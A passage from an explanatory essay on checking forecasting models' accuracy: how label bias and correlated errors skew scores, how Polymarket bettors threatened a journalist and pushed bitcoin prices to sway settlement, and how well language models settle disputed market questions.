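Planted errors leave the judgement path open because annotators still see the suggestions, but they do show how often reviewers accept wrong answers, which is the α in the correction formula. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the model's own. The emissions workers, for example, were much better at catching wrong digits than misapplied reporting rules. If a team planted wrong digits in a task where the model mostly misapplied rules, it would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch the model's errors.

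### When blind labels are worse

Blind labels can be less accurate than assisted ones, but when they are used to score the model, the extra errors mostly make the score less precise. If blind labellers are wrong 15% of the time instead of 5%, the standard error of the corrected score from 500 labels rises from 2.1 points to 2.9.

Taking the majority verdict of several readers can reduce labelling errors. If three people each err independently 15% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only about 6% of the time. But a majority vote is not suitable for every disagreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which specialist supplied the labels. When clinicians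 have defensible reasons to differ, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping their separate answers and reporting where the AI falls within the range.

The objection is most serious when people and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose the model misreads 20% of films because it misses faint pneumonias, and blind doctors miss three-quarters of those same pneumonias but make no other errors. The model will match the blind labels on 95% of films, although its true accuracy is 80%. The correction formula, which assumes unrelated errors, gives an accuracy of 114%. The team would notice that this is impossible, but a smaller overlap in errors would give a believable figure that is still too high.

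These labels already meet the offline condition, and hiding the prediction from more doctors wouldn't help if they all missed the same faint shadows. The team would need evidence that shows what the film does not, such as a CT scan of every patient in the sample.

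## Outside sources and automatic resolution

A CT scan of every patient is an example of an outside source, which is evidence that people or machines produce without using the model's prediction. Death records, laboratory tests, official statistics, news reports and market prices can serve the same purpose. An outside source is independent of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

1. Whoever or whatever produces it does not have the prediction.
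2. It covers the same cases in the same way, whatever the prediction was.
3. Nobody who gains from the result can change it.

A death registry nearly meets all three conditions. The clerk who records a death doesn't know what a hospital's model predicted, the registry aims to cover everyone, and a false entry would be hard to maintain. The recorded cause of death is less reliable, because the doctor who wrote "pneumonia" on the certificate may have seen the model's flag first.

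A laboratory test gives the same result for a given blood sample whatever a sepsis alert predicted, but the alert can influence which patients are tested. In the Saudi trial, staff took more blood cultures when they could see the alert. The results are independent of the alert only if every patient in the study is tested.

An official statistic such as the unemployment rate usually comes from a fixed survey and calculation. The statisticians have probably read the forecasts, but their method leaves little room for the forecasts to influence the figure. A government that wants a better figure before an election is a greater risk, so it matters a lot how well the law protects the agency from ministers. Agencies also revise their figures, so a forecasting question has to specify which release counts.

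Prediction markets often rely on news reports and price feeds, and people with bets have tried to change both.

### A reporter and a missile

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count under the rules, so No bettors would win if only debris had landed.

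In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how bettors tried to make him change the report. Strangers emailed him to ask for a correction, and someone circulated a forged message in which he appeared to agree to one. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Then someone using the name Haim threatened Fabian over WhatsApp, citing details about his family and saying that the bettors stood to lose $900,000.

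The *Washington Post* reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike* says that Fabian briefly considered revising his post. He left it unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

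Fabian apparently didn't know about the bet when he wrote the report, so his first version was independent of it. The pressure came later, while a correction could still affect the result. A market's rules could count only what a source has published by a set time. Later threats would then be pointless, but honest corrections wouldn't count either. Requiring several news outlets to agree helps only if each has checked the facts separately. One person who emailed Fabian complained that another news site was already quoting him, so anyone who counted both reports would have counted one observation twice.

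### A price that traders could push

Settling a market from a price feed requires no reporter and no judgement. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract, which opened for trading on 12 February 2026, pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. A service called Chainlink combines prices from many exchanges, and software settles the contract automatically. Polymarket's odds are not an input to the feed, but someone who holds the contract can try to move the price by buying or selling bitcoin in the last few seconds.

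Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, examined about 16,000 of these contracts from February to April. They measured the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. In the last ten seconds before settlement, this imbalance was about 50% larger, relative to earlier in the window, than it had been before Polymarket offered such contracts. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of contracts whose odds were near 50-50 just before settlement, when a small price move could decide the result.

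Within ten seconds of settlement, about a quarter of the price movement reversed in the close contracts and a tenth in the others. If the late orders had reflected real news about bitcoin, the price should have stayed at its new level. An innocent explanation is that firms that had sold the contracts were trading bitcoin to protect themselves against losses. Dai and colleagues reply that such firms would have traded gradually through the five minutes, and would have had little risk left to protect against once one side was almost certain to win.

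The researchers classified the tenth of contracts with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. Among contracts in which one side had at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end, that side lost 34% of the time in manipulated contracts where the late trading went against it, compared with 1% of the time in normal contracts. A 99% forecast for such a favourite has an expected Brier loss of about 0.01 if these favourites lose 1% of the time, and 0.33 if they lose 34% of the time.

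A large late sale can push the price below its starting point whatever the seller's motive, so the 34% figure doesn't prove manipulation by itself. The evidence from profits is also weaker than it looks, because Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as manipulators partly because each had made at least $2,000 in the manipulated contracts. They then report that these accounts made $8.2 million in those contracts and roughly broke even in the rest. Anyone who picked the accounts that made the most money in a random tenth of contracts could find a similar pattern through luck alone.

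A change in the rules provided better evidence. In August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds. A push that lasts ten seconds moves such an average only a sixth as far. The table compares the periods before and after the change:

| | Single price, February–April | Single price, May–August | 60-second average, August–October |
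|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in late order imbalance | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Favourites that lost after a push against them | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Favourites that lost in normal contracts | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Here a favourite is a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, measured ten seconds before the end in the first two periods and 60 seconds before the end in the last. Averaging necessarily made late pushes less decisive, so the lower rows mainly show that the new rule worked as intended. The top row is better evidence of traders' motives, because much of the late trading stopped once it was no longer profitable. Traders also had less reason to push in a longer contract. When Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled, the late imbalance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal afterwards.

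Chainlink's feed may have reported bitcoin's price correctly every time, but the traders had changed the price itself, so this is an example of the event path. The odds could add to their incentive, because when one side has a 95% chance, a share in the other costs about 5 cents and pays $1 if that side wins. An AI forecaster trained on these labels would be rewarded for predicting when someone was likely to push the price, which is of little use to a person who wants to know about bitcoin.

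### AI models that settle questions

A language model could settle questions that take more interpretation than looking up a price. It holds no bets and isn't penalized for disagreeing with the majority. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to search the web and settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions that already had a final ruling. (This is Junhao Wen, not the Wen of the RLHF experiment.) They ran each model three times on every question and took its most common answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the ruling on 232 questions (89.58%), and the worst matched 71.43%.

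The researchers relied on the prompt, which told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. A model that came across a report of the decision could still have repeated it.

Even without such leaks, agreement with past rulings would not measure accuracy, because the rulings can be wrong. Liu and colleagues treat the Yes ruling on Ukraine's mineral deal as a mistake, and a model that correctly answered No would have been marked wrong. Suppose 26 of the 259 rulings, about a tenth, were wrong. DeepSeek agreed with 89.58% of the rulings, so it could have been right on as few as 206 questions (80%), if it agreed with all 26 wrong rulings, or as many as 258 (nearly 100%), if it disagreed with all of them. To narrow the range, someone would have to resolve a random sample of the questions again from scratch.

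A platform can't easily avoid the problem by screening out questions likely to cause disputes. When Wen and colleagues gave models only a question's rules and dates and asked whether a dispute would follow, the best model was right 57% of the time on a set where guessing would score 50%.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether several models would do better together than alone. Three models received the same web pages, up to ten per question, and settled 1,189 questions from Kalshi. Each model matched Kalshi's rulings on 81% to 82% of the questions. A vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this only to 83.43%.

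If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, a simple majority vote should have reached about 91%. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. On about 114 questions, all three gave the same wrong answer, so no vote could have corrected it.

Kota also tried a debate, in which the models read one another's reasoning and answered again. This scored only 76.11%. Kota attributes the low score to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the study's counts don't support that explanation. After reading the others' reasoning, the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers. Most of the gap must therefore have existed before the debate began, perhaps because the prompts were different.

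Automatic resolution works much better on some questions than on others. The weighted vote matched Kalshi on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. When all three models agreed with high average confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they matched Kalshi 97.87% of the time. A platform could settle those questions automatically and leave the rest to people. But the rest would include most of the ambiguous questions, where a visible forecast is most likely to influence a person's judgement.

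The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones in these studies and would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still need the right evidence. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the start of 2026. The search returned ten forecasts from 2023 and 2024 and no actual prices. All three models answered No, although the index had passed that level.

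### When the forecaster and the resolver share information

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when one AI system makes the forecast and a similar one settles the question. Suppose the forecaster is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the resolver on 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the forecaster matches the resolver's labels

(0.80 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 74%

of the time. Now suppose that both learned from the same articles, and that the forecaster also makes every mistake the resolver makes. The forecaster then matches the labels 90% of the time, although it is no better at forecasting. The resolver never saw the forecast, so the test meets the offline condition and still overstates the forecaster's accuracy by ten points.

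A published forecast can link the two systems in the same way. If a newspaper predicts that a parliament will pass a bill, the forecaster may rely on the article, and months later the resolver may mistake the same article for evidence that the bill passed. If the article quotes a market price, and a researcher is testing the accuracy of that price, the price has helped to produce its own label and the test fails the offline condition.

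According to Kota, part of UMA's AI resolver system compares the resolver's answers with live Polymarket prices as a quality check. Suppose the Polymarket crowd is right on 85% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the resolver on 90%, with unrelated mistakes. They agree on 780 questions, including 15 that both get wrong. If a researcher keeps only the answers that agree with the price, the crowd will score 100% on those questions. If a perfect human judge settles the other 220, the crowd will score 86.5% on the full set, which is still above its true 85% because nobody has rechecked the 15 shared mistakes.

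### Making a dishonest vote unprofitable

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a system that keeps human voters but makes them risk at least as much as they could gain by cheating. It has four steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, as in UMA's procedure.
2. After a challenge, the system estimates how much a wrong answer could earn, for example from the value of the open bets. Voters commit stake to the question, and the vote goes ahead only if they commit enough.
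3. The winning answer settles the market immediately, but the stake behind it stays locked for a time.
4. While the stake is locked, anyone can put down a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the voters who backed it lose the stake they committed, which helps to compensate the traders who lost out.

The required stake is π/α, where π is the most that anyone could gain from a wrong answer and α is the share of the votes needed to decide the result. If a wrong answer could earn $65,000 and the threshold is 65%, voters must commit at least $100,000. A group forcing the wrong answer would need at least $65,000 of that stake and would lose it on appeal, so it could not profit. Under UMA's current rules, a losing voter forfeits only 0.1% of their stake. Voters in the proposed system could use the same stake for several questions, within a limit on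 the total obligations it covers.

The researchers simulated the system with data from 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions. For 24 of them, the required stake was larger than everything UMA's voters held, so the system could not have secured a vote. For the rest, the researchers estimated how large a reward would persuade enough voters to check the evidence. The reward depends on what checking costs each voter:

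| Average cost of checking | Reward sufficient for 99% of the questions |
|---|---|
| $0.20, with help from AI | About $20 |
| $1, or five minutes' work | About $120 |
| $4, or twenty minutes' work | About $480 |

Each of the three rewards is below the usual $750 bond, so the bond forfeited by the loser of a challenge could pay for it. The rewards are low partly because one or a few large voters can often supply all the stake a question needs. That much stake makes cheating unprofitable, but it means very few people decide the label, and nobody would correct their honest mistakes without an appeal.

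The guarantee against profitable cheating also depends on the strong assumptions that voters who check the evidence always learn the right answer, that someone appeals every manipulated result, and that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The simulation measures the possible gain by the open bets on Polymarket and leaves out bets on the same event elsewhere. The model covers only questions with a definite answer, so it does not apply to disputes like the one over Zelensky's suit.

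A successful appeal punishes the voters but does not reverse the settlement. The wrong answer would stay in the market's records, so researchers would have to take their label from the reviewer's verdict. That verdict would be a blind label only if the reviewer had not seen the market price or anything that revealed it. The proposal does not require this, and its financial penalties do not reduce anchoring.

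### Events that the prediction brought about

Even a source that meets all three conditions can only record what happened. For example, the intensive care patient died after the hospital withheld ECMO because of a model's 9% prediction. The death registry had no access to the prediction, and nobody tampered with the entry. The registry correctly recorded the death, but the prediction may have caused it.

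Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 9% chance of survival, and 9 of them would survive without ECMO and 40 with it. The hospital withholds ECMO from all of them, and 91 die. The survival rate in the registry matches the model's prediction exactly, although 31 of the dead would have lived if the model had given them a high enough chance to qualify for ECMO.

Checking the registry against burial records would only confirm the 91 deaths. To estimate how those patients would have fared on ECMO, the hospital would need data on similar patients whose treatment did not depend on the model's prediction, such as those given ECMO in a silent trial, where doctors do not see the prediction.
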